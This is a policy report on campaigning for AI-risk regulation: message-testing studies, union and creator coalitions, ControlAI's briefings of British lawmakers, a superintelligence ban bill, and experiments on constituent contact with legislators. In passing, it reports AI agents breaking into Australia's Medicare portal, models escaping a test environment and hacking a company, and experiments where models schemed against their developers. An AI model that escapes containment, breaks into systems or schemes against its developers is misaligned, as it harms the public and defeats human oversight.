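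Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a randomized trial published in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing each harm made them to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

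More than a quarter of the participants also took the small step of signing a real petition for AI regulation. The overall figure doesn't show which harm prompted them to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It may make people act, or people who are already politically active may get angry more easily.

Messages about extinction did badly in both the American and the British tests, which is the most consistent finding in this research. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but only moderately well in Britain. Environmental harm was the most effective theme in Britain, but the American researchers did not test it, so we don't know whether it would have beaten jobs in the United States too.

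Both tests also took place before the summer of 2026. A repeat could now include a message about the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. That incident involved a loss of control, but it had already happened and affected a service people know, so the message might do much better than a warning about extinction.

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting could fail in a real campaign.

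### Why some advocates would still lead with extinction

A message that does badly on average can still reach the few people who will do most of the work. Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet about jobs, and 100 sign a petition but only one volunteers. Another 1,000 read a leaflet about extinction, and 40 sign but five volunteer. The first leaflet would do better in a test that counts signatures, but a group short of organizers might prefer the second. Some people do seem to respond this way. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, to act. They infer that such people are unusual, which is probably true, but a small group may need to recruit unusual people first.

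Leading with extinction is also more honest for groups that consider it the main danger. If such a group talks to the public only about jobs, a journalist can easily find its statements about extinction and ask why it left them out. Jess Whittlestone's warning about using other goals as a pretext applies to talking to voters as well as to ministers.

Warnings about extinction also lead more directly to the policies these groups want. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI has a reason to support a slowdown, while someone who fears losing their job might accept compensation instead.

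ControlAI has used warnings of extinction successfully in private briefings with British lawmakers, but that doesn't show they would work on voters. A lawmaker can question the speaker, ask an aide to check the claims and take a public position the next day. A voter may see the message for 20 seconds between other videos, and can do little about it alone. Poor results in a public message test are likewise weak evidence against warning lawmakers of extinction in a briefing.

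A lawmaker persuaded by a briefing must still explain her vote to people who never attended one. She might find it easier to defend a law on escaped AI models by describing how an AI agent could disrupt a hospital. An advocacy group can reasonably emphasize different points to different audiences if it would be comfortable with each audience hearing what it told the other.

### A coalition of unions and conservatives

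People who would ignore an AI researcher may listen to a union leader or pastor they know. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a specialist in climate communication, argues that nobody is training trusted outsiders, such as doctors and religious leaders, to talk about AI risk. It proposes copying Climate Outreach, a British charity that divides the public into seven groups by their values, works out what moves each group and whom it trusts, and shares its findings for free. The post predicts that this would shift opinion modestly, by between a few percentage points and the low double digits. One commenter questioned whether a lack of public engagement was what held AI safety back.

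*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has many supporters who could serve as such messengers. About 40 organizations have endorsed it, from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, to the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life. According to the Future of Life Institute, individual supporters include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

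Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the declaration contains 34 principles under five themes. One of them repeats the Future of Life Institute's earlier call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, so unions and family groups have endorsed a demand directly about loss of control. But an organization that signs 34 principles may intend to work on only two or three. When union leaders gathered with Bernie Sanders in April 2026, the speeches quoted in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) were mostly about putting human workers first, although AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler also called the race to advance AI reckless.

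Ekō, an online campaigning group, is trying to turn the declaration into a mass petition. Its main appeal, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), begins with billionaires and goes on to children, energy bills and healthcare costs. Another version, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), sets a goal of one million signatures, which Ekō says would give the campaign "a powerful public mandate".

People who sign the statement there ask governments to protect dignity, creativity, work and relationships, and to hold AI companies accountable. The statement does not mention superintelligence, so even a million signatures would not show that the signers wanted to ban it. A senator could satisfy much of the statement with a law on workplace software.

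The two sides of the AI debate have also held at least one protest together. In February 2026, PauseAI UK organized a march in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. About 300 people took part, roughly half from each group. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest ever solely about AI's risks. The march showed that the two groups could work together, but it did not show that a joint protest would draw a large crowd.

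A newer alliance with a similar name, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organizations and plans campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Tests so far fall well short of proving that any message does this for frontier AI.

### Online creators

Safety groups can reach far more people through popular video creators than through their own channels. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science program *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

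The Team Human pledge uses the same approach on a larger scale. Its statement, in *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, says that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. This is much more specific than Ekō's statement, so signing it is better evidence that someone supports action on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and asks for postal codes so it can send each signature to the signer's own representative.

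The creators behind the pledge have more than 300 million subscribers in total, about a quarter of whom follow the engineer and science presenter Mark Rober. Someone who follows three of the channels is counted three times, and the total includes children and people outside the United States. If one subscriber in 1,000 signed, the pledge would have 300,000 signatures. That would average about 690 for each seat in the House of Representatives if every signer were American, but the actual average would be lower because some would not be.

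The creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines cited AI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Their followers' reasons probably vary at least as much.

Counts of subscribers, views and signatures show how many people a campaign reached or persuaded to fill in a form, but not how many were already worried or would later call a lawmaker. A campaign could track later action by giving creators a different link for each message, then checking after a month which links had brought in people who did something further. It could separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message by having a union official, a pastor and an AI researcher read the same script to randomly chosen audiences.

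### What a proxy issue costs

A proxy issue is one that campaigners use to recruit people for a different goal. The main danger is that a policy can satisfy the recruits without achieving that goal.

| What brought people in | A policy that might satisfy them | Its likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A local data center | A local ban or lower power bills | Small, if companies build elsewhere |
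| Lost jobs | Retraining or compensation | Small |
| Harm to children | Age limits on chatbots | Small, unless the law also requires safety testing |
| Scams and deepfakes | Criminal penalties for users | Small, because developers have no new duties |
| An AI agent breaking into a public service | A duty to report escapes | Direct |

Data centers are the most tempting proxy issue for AI risk campaigners, since local voters rejected them almost everywhere in November 2026. Relying on them is risky, though, because many opponents would probably stop campaigning once they had won a better site or cheaper electricity.

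Trippenbach and colleagues think that the right laws can avoid this problem. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting movement for "the environment". But they warn that politicians could instead pass age restrictions or symbolic bans that calm the public without building any ability to oversee AI. Campaigners would have to deliberately link each everyday harm to broader rules.

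Britain and Australia provide some evidence for both possibilities. Labour's ban on sexually explicit deepfakes gave the ban's supporters what they wanted but brought rules for frontier developers no closer. In Australia, anger about copyright and data centers probably helped to produce a set of standards. Ministers later added frontier safety rules to those standards, but only because of the Medicare breach.

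A group that recruits people through local fights over data centers can check whether they will support anything else. It could ask them to contact their senator about the law on escaped models while the local fight is still going on. If hardly any do, the group should not count them as supporters when it tells Congress how many people want action on AI risk.

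## Can a campaign win over lawmakers one at a time?

ControlAI has spent two years meeting privately with British lawmakers to warn them about extinction from AI. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Four months later, the government refused to support a bill that ControlAI had written. A small staff can evidently recruit supporters quickly on an unfamiliar subject, but there is much less evidence that those supporters can get a law passed.

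### From cold email to signature

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains how she and her colleagues got meetings. She first approached politicians with a known interest in AI, found this slow, and began emailing others as well. When they did not answer, she wrote again, sometimes many times, and nobody got angry.

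Her offer of a 45-minute briefing appealed to more of them than she had expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Around 80–85% of the politicians she met knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT.

Two ControlAI staff usually attend a briefing, which combines several elements:

1. They show the politician the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and the list of people who signed it. An unknown adviser who says that AI could kill everyone has to prove it. If Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies say so, the politician is more likely to ask why they are worried.
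2. They explain that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming each behavior, so even experts cannot fully explain what the systems do. They may show experiments in which models schemed against their developers.
3. They compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them.
4. They bring press articles and polls, including a YouGov survey in which 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that systems are safe before release.
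5. They ask the politician to sign the statement, and then ask which colleagues might also want a briefing.

Some politicians suspect that chief executives talk about extinction to attract investors. ControlAI answers that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars to do the same. One politician was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. A staff member said that ChatGPT was only good for mediocre chicken recipes.

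In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what one person could do. She now suggests next steps earlier in the meeting. She found that a politician's background affected the conversation more than their party did, and she advises against changing the message to suit the listener.

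### What the signers agreed to

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians later signed the statement, but signing it means accepting less than this suggests.

The statement begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A signer can accept that they said this without sharing their view. It then asserts directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request that Britain deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their own leaders to keep it.

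The statement does not mention a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI argued for one later, once politicians knew the subject better. A signature is therefore fairly good evidence that a lawmaker would support a binding duty to report escaped models, but weak evidence that they would vote for a ban.

Signers can also have other aims. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, is one of the campaign's leading supporters. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, quotes her as saying that success would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI, as well as official recognition of the threat from superintelligence. Ministers could provide the investment without doing anything about superintelligence.

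### How support grew

ControlAI wants the danger to become "common knowledge", meaning that lawmakers know about it and know that their colleagues do too. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because each had to take an unusual position almost alone. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that it grew faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted.

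By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings. Of these, 42% were for MPs, 35% for peers (members of the House of Lords) and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), said about one in two of those briefed went on to support the campaign.

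If a third of the first 70 politicians signed and half of all 140 did, about two-thirds of the second 70 must have signed. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, and colleagues may also have introduced it to people who already leaned its way. Some of the later signatures may have come from early contacts who signed months after their briefing. Politicians who joined because their friends had joined may have examined the argument less closely than the first ten did.

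The campaign gained signatures more slowly in 2026. The total rose from roughly 25 in May 2025 to over 100 in December, or about 11 a month. It then took five months to reach 125, and Ahmed still gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July. ControlAI may have been busy with its bill and with other countries, or it may already have reached most of the politicians who were easy to persuade. García Martínez wrote early in 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament.

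Members of the public also helped, though apparently not much in Britain. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 forum post, lgonza and a co-author report that British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails and estimate that these led directly to only five to ten signatures. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

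### Was the campaign unusually fast?

The same post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks its recruitment speed at or near the top. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in sixteen months, or about 94 a year. The post counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, and counting from then lowers the rate to about 75 a year.

The choice of whom to count matters more. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 are MPs. The table shows how many MPs each of the most comparable campaigns recruited per year, calculated from the post's figures.

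| Campaign | Supporters | Period | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 47 MPs | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 45 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

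ControlAI signed up MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The other five campaigns are less useful for comparison. Greenpeace, for example, collected pledges from voters, and another campaign from local councillors.

The authors rated how much each campaign asked of lawmakers and how new its issue was, and listed its staff and other advantages, but did not adjust these rates statistically. The comparisons favor ControlAI, which had only about three people working on the British parliament. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, 61% public support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

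But a campaign can also benefit when its issue is new. Few politicians had taken a position on superintelligence, so an MP could sign without contradicting an earlier vote or annoying an organized group of constituents.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They relied largely on ControlAI's own figures, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that donors should give it more money. They disclose all this and invite criticism. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

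### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI expects some supporters to speak publicly and then act in Parliament, and several have. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on AI risk. In the first, Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). In the second, on an international moratorium, one speaker cited the British committee whose 14-day limit on human embryo experiments had helped set a global standard before scientists could keep embryos alive that long.

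PauseAI UK (2026), another campaign group besides ControlAI, told Parliament that it had helped organize a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter signed by over 60 politicians.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has gone furthest. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In July he wrote an article urging the government to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. On September 8 he introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence.

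ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is much more demanding than the statement was. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralize or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This is narrower than the test in the Sanders-Casar bill's summary, which covers systems that match human performance across many tasks.

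However, the British bill would also ban steps toward superintelligence. It could be an offense to work on improving an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without meaningful human direction. Automating AI research would also be an offense, although leading AI companies already do this to some extent. Intending the work to be beneficial would not be a defense. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

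The government said the ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham to support it (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

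| What lawmakers did | When | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the statement asking for binding regulation | By May 2026 | 125, of whom 93 sit at Westminster |
| Co-sponsored the shutdown amendment | March 2026 | 11 MPs |
| Signed the letter supporting a ban | September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers |

The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement is, because it backs a particular bill. If more than about two-thirds of the letter's signers had also signed the statement, ControlAI kept most of its 93 Westminster supporters when it made a much harder request. But the letter followed a summer of attacks by AI agents, which may have persuaded some of the signers.

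### Why the supporters could not pass it

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favor of a new law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because the government controls most of the time in Parliament. According to Parallel Parliament, often only bills whose sponsors won priority in a ballot get a chance to progress. Sobel's bill did not have that priority, and its second reading was scheduled for November 13.

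A long list of supporters can achieve little under these rules. Zero Hour's bill was backed by 246 parliamentarians, but when it came up without time for debate in July 2025, MPs had only to call out "Object" to postpone it until the following May (Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate*).

The 47 or so MPs who support ControlAI make up about 7% of the Commons. Its 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures have no vote at Westminster. Peers do not face voters, so they risk less by signing, but their support still matters because no party has a majority in the Lords and peers can amend government bills there. The cybersecurity bill was in the Lords when ministers added their own AI measures in October, which gave peers who had attended briefings a chance to press for more.

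AI companies have concentrated on the people who decide which bills the government introduces. According to lgonza and a co-author, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They note that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office.

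It is hard to find a government decision that ControlAI clearly caused. The September letter asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and in November he announced he would. But the G20 was an obvious place for a British prime minister to propose one, and his principles did not include a ban. Sobel had tried to put AI rules into the cybersecurity bill seven months before ministers did, but they acted only after AI agents had attacked government systems.

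Ministers' statements are not much help either. In February 2026 one told the Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary" (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan used almost the same phrase in October, and by early December the government was still rejecting a frontier AI law.

### How the Big Ask became law

The most encouraging precedent for ControlAI is the Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005 with Thom Yorke of Radiohead to demand a law requiring cuts in Britain's greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations joined a coalition. Eventually 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion, a formal way for MPs to record their support. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November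 2008.

Signing an early day motion commits an MP to very little, so the 412 signatures cannot have been enough by themselves. They mattered because so many voters had asked for them, and because the parties had started to compete over the issue. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, used the environment to change his party's image and called for a climate bill. Labour then risked looking less green than the Conservatives. In October 2006 the Stern Review, a report for the Treasury, argued that acting on climate change would cost less than ignoring it. Ministers announced their own bill about two weeks later and gave it government time in Parliament, which an individual MP could not have done.

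ControlAI has supporters in several parties, but individual supporters do not threaten a government the way a rival party leader can. It also has far less public pressure behind it than the climate campaign did. British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails, while 200,000 people wrote to their MPs about climate change. Friends of the Earth had ten to twenty people working on Parliament and could draw on nearly two decades of public argument about global warming.

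The Big Ask is one famous success, and other campaigns may have had the same advantages and failed. Still, it suggests that ControlAI would gain more from one party leader who wants to outdo the government on AI safety than from another 50 backbench signatures. A leader is unlikely to try this unless voters care about the issue, so private briefings probably cannot replace public campaigning.

### What to count instead

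Signatures are a reasonable measure of a campaign's first year, when the main question is whether anyone will listen. After that, a campaign learns more by counting the actions lawmakers take at some risk to themselves. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs disobeyed their party's instructions and voted for a referendum on the European Union. David Cameron learned more about their determination from that vote than he could have from their names on a pledge.

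Supporters can also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak but 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection from this because its supporters come from different parties.

ControlAI could track how many signers question a minister, sponsor an amendment or vote against their party within a year. It could also test how much its briefings matter by inviting lawmakers in random order. If those invited first were more likely to speak or vote for AI rules before the others were invited, the invitations would be the most likely reason.

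### The American campaign

ControlAI's work in Washington is newer and smaller. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with the politicians themselves. Meeting aides may matter more in Congress, where aides do much of the work on bills. But ControlAI also faces much more competition in Washington. According to figures García Martínez quotes, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024.

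Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, 2026, fifteen days after Sobel introduced his. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. According to Cappelletti, the American bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems capable of the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". This resembles ControlAI's approach of defining superintelligence by the harm it could do. But the resemblance does not show that ControlAI influenced the bill, because Sanders had also met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued for stopping AI development.

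There is better evidence from Canada that the method works outside Britain. One staff member there met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, at which he testified. In Congress, persuading one committee chair could achieve more than persuading dozens of British backbenchers. Democrats will take over every committee in January 2027, so the value of ControlAI's meetings in Washington will depend heavily on whether they included the incoming chairs.

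## Which actions by ordinary people have measurable effects?

Someone without ControlAI's staff or contacts can write to a lawmaker, visit one, give money, march, or comment on a proposed rule. The best evidence is for emails and phone calls, because researchers have run experiments that randomly chose which legislators heard from their constituents. In two of these, a small number of messages raised support for a bill by 12 to 20 percentage points. Both were in American state legislatures, on bills that few people were following, so messages about AI to Congress or Parliament probably have a much smaller effect.

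Random assignment matters in studies of letters to lawmakers because Americans are more likely to contact legislators from their own party. If researchers only compared lawmakers who got many letters with those who got few, they would credit the letters with votes that lawmakers who already agreed with the writers would have cast anyway.

### Emails and phone calls

Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher, worked with a New Hampshire coalition for smoke-free workplaces, whose supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023), which summarizes work he first published in 2009. The forum post *Writing Your Representatives* puts the average at only three emails per legislator. But each New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000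 constituents, so even three emails on one bill may be unusual.

Bergan ran a second experiment with Rick Cole in Michigan in 2011, on a bill that would make schools adopt policies against bullying. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, then put those who agreed straight through (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 constituent calls.

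Legislators who got calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not detectably vary with their party or the safety of their seat, and 65 calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that even a handful of calls is enough to influence them. The experiment was too small to rule out modest differences between the groups, but it suggests that a campaign with 66 callers should have 22 call each of three legislators instead of having them all call one.

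The Michigan bill passed easily, so the calls changed some votes but not the result. Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on an issue that gets more publicity or divides the parties. Some AI legislation is still about as obscure as the bullying bill. Very few people might call about a state committee's vote on which agency should receive reports of escaped models, whereas a great many would call about a vote in Congress on banning superintelligence.

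Members of Congress also represent far more people. At New Hampshire's rate of one email per 1,000 constituents, a member of the US House would get about 760 emails and a British MP about 100. Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

*Writing Your Representatives* tries to allow for this. Its model assumes smaller effects than the experiments found, estimates how often a few extra votes would change a result, and scales up by population. It then doubles the number of messages needed in Congress, because Congress gets more attention. The median estimate for changing one result is 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. The Congress estimate is far more than the 160,000 or so messages that ControlAI's supporters had sent.

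The model gives every message equal weight, but the Michigan experiment suggests that the first few messages to each office produce most of the effect. If so, the model underestimates the effect of a small campaign that reaches many offices and overestimates the effect of sending a large number of emails to a few.

A campaign also has to persuade people to write. In July 2019, the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second Brexit referendum, ran an experiment with 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed one. It emailed a random four-fifths of them, asking them to write to their MP. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports that 3.4% of those emailed used the campaign's online tool to do so, compared with 0.1% of the rest. This produced 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, or about ten per MP.

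Stressing urgency made no difference. Nor, on average, did telling people that their MP disagreed with them, though it did encourage past donors to write. The experiment did not measure how MPs responded, and Parliament never approved a second referendum. At the same rate, an AI safety group's 10,000 supporters would send about 330 emails, or roughly one for every two MPs.

### Telling lawmakers what voters think

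Messages from constituents may work because lawmakers want to follow public opinion but don't know what it is. Butler and Nickerson tested this in New Mexico (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They surveyed 10,690 people about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

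Legislators talk to one another, so some who did not receive results may have heard about a colleague's, which would make the experiment understate the effect. Alexander Coppock estimated in 2014 that the true effect was nearly twice as large, but he later found an error in his code. After correcting it, he concluded in *Information Spillovers* (2016) that there was not enough evidence that secondhand information had changed anyone's vote.

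Politicians can badly misjudge their constituents' opinions. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) used 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014 to compare their guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by over 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control.

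Broockman and Skovron think part of the reason is who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member's office to express an opinion. The researchers did not run an experiment, so other causes are possible. If Broockman and Skovron are right, a senator who hears about AI mainly from companies and their employees could easily underestimate how many voters want regulation.

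Offering politicians data doesn't always correct such mistakes. In two experiments reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' views. Only 11% did so in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, and those who looked were no better at judging local opinion afterward.

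The New Mexico legislators may have paid more attention because they received results for their own district on proposals they were about to consider. A group with a district poll on the law about escaped models would therefore do better to give the lawmaker the result shortly before a vote than to send a link to a website. This helps only if the proposal is popular, because an accurate poll that shows opposition can lose the bill votes.

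### Why expert briefings did not work

Giving legislators facts about a bill had no detectable effect in the four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). Between 2016 and 2018, three lobbyists in two state legislatures gave policy research to legislators chosen at random. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators on bills in person. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges and universities sent research on student aid and grants, mostly by email.

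The researchers measured support by whether legislators cosponsored the veterans' bills or tweeted in favor of the education programs. Legislators who heard from the lobbyists were no more supportive than the others. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted.

In the veterans' experiment, a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. This raised their support by about 4 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for the fact that the staffer had, by chance, been given some of the more popular bills. The information was evidently useful, but legislators seem to have trusted it more from someone who was not campaigning for the bills.

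These results are compatible with Bergan's, because a constituent who calls shows a legislator that a voter cares about a bill, while a lobbyist explains what the bill does. In an experiment by Alan Yan, cited by Camp and colleagues, calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

Lobbyists may also have more influence while a bill is still being drafted. Those in these experiments stepped in after the bills' contents were largely settled, and they usually contacted each legislator only once or twice, whereas professional lobbyists say their influence comes from long relationships. The experiments are a reason for caution about ControlAI's briefings, but not a close test of them, because ControlAI introduces lawmakers to an unfamiliar subject and keeps in touch.

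### What staff say about letters and visits

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has repeatedly asked their staff what would influence a lawmaker who had not yet decided how to vote. These are the answers of 194 staff members surveyed in late 2010, from Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011):

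| Contact with the Washington office | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 46% | 51% |
| Individual letter | 20% | 70% |
| Individual email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Identical form email | 1% | 50% |

Whether a message is personal or identical to others matters much more to staff than whether it comes on paper or by email. One reason is that 53% of them thought most form-letter campaigns sent messages without the constituent's knowledge or approval. They found a message most helpful when it explained how a bill would affect the district.

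Another of the foundation's surveys suggests that it takes far fewer personal messages than form messages to get an office to act. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personal emails would get their office's attention. Only 16% said that fewer than 50 form emails would make their office consider the requested action. Many state legislative offices threw away messages from people outside the district (Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*).

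Congressional staff have continued to rate visits as influential. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen Centric Advocacy* (2017) reports that 99% of staff in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015 said visits had some or a lot of influence. Staff seem to rate letters as less influential than they once did. In the foundation's earlier report, *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, 44% said individual letters had a lot of influence, more than twice the share in 2010.

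These answers are unreliable because staff have good reason to say that constituents matter more than lobbyists, even if that isn't true in their office. The surveys also measure opinions about influence rather than votes. The veteran's briefings are the closest thing to an experimental test of a visit. They had no effect, but he was there as an advocate for veterans and not as each legislator's constituent.

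Form emails might also have more effect than staff admit in places where few people write to their representatives. The New Hampshire emails produced the largest effect in this research, and *Writing Your Representatives* judges that they were probably mostly form letters. In Congress, at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form emails, which interns and junior staff log by subject. About half of offices list only the most common subjects in their summary for senior staff, so the member may never see the count that one more form email adds to.

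Lawmakers also discount people who disagree with them. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes found that state and local politicians rated the imaginary writer of a letter as less knowledgeable when the letter opposed their view. Bergan and two colleagues ran a similar test on local politicians with emails about the minimum wage. Politicians were more likely to think the writer understood the issue when the email summarized and cited a study. Claiming to have read a lot about the issue helped less. The test measured opinions of an invented constituent, so it does not show that citing a study changes votes.

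### Meeting an MP

In Britain, ordinary constituents can often get a meeting with their MP. MPs hold regular "surgeries", where any constituent can raise a problem for 10 to 15 minutes. In June 2026, PauseAI UK asked supporters to lobby for a law making AI companies liable for damage their models cause. Hutchinson (2026), in *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*, says the group supplied a policy briefing, a draft email and directions to the right entrance. Michelle Hutchinson had never written to or met her MP, Anneliese Dodds, but she and two others from Oxford got a 45-minute meeting with her.

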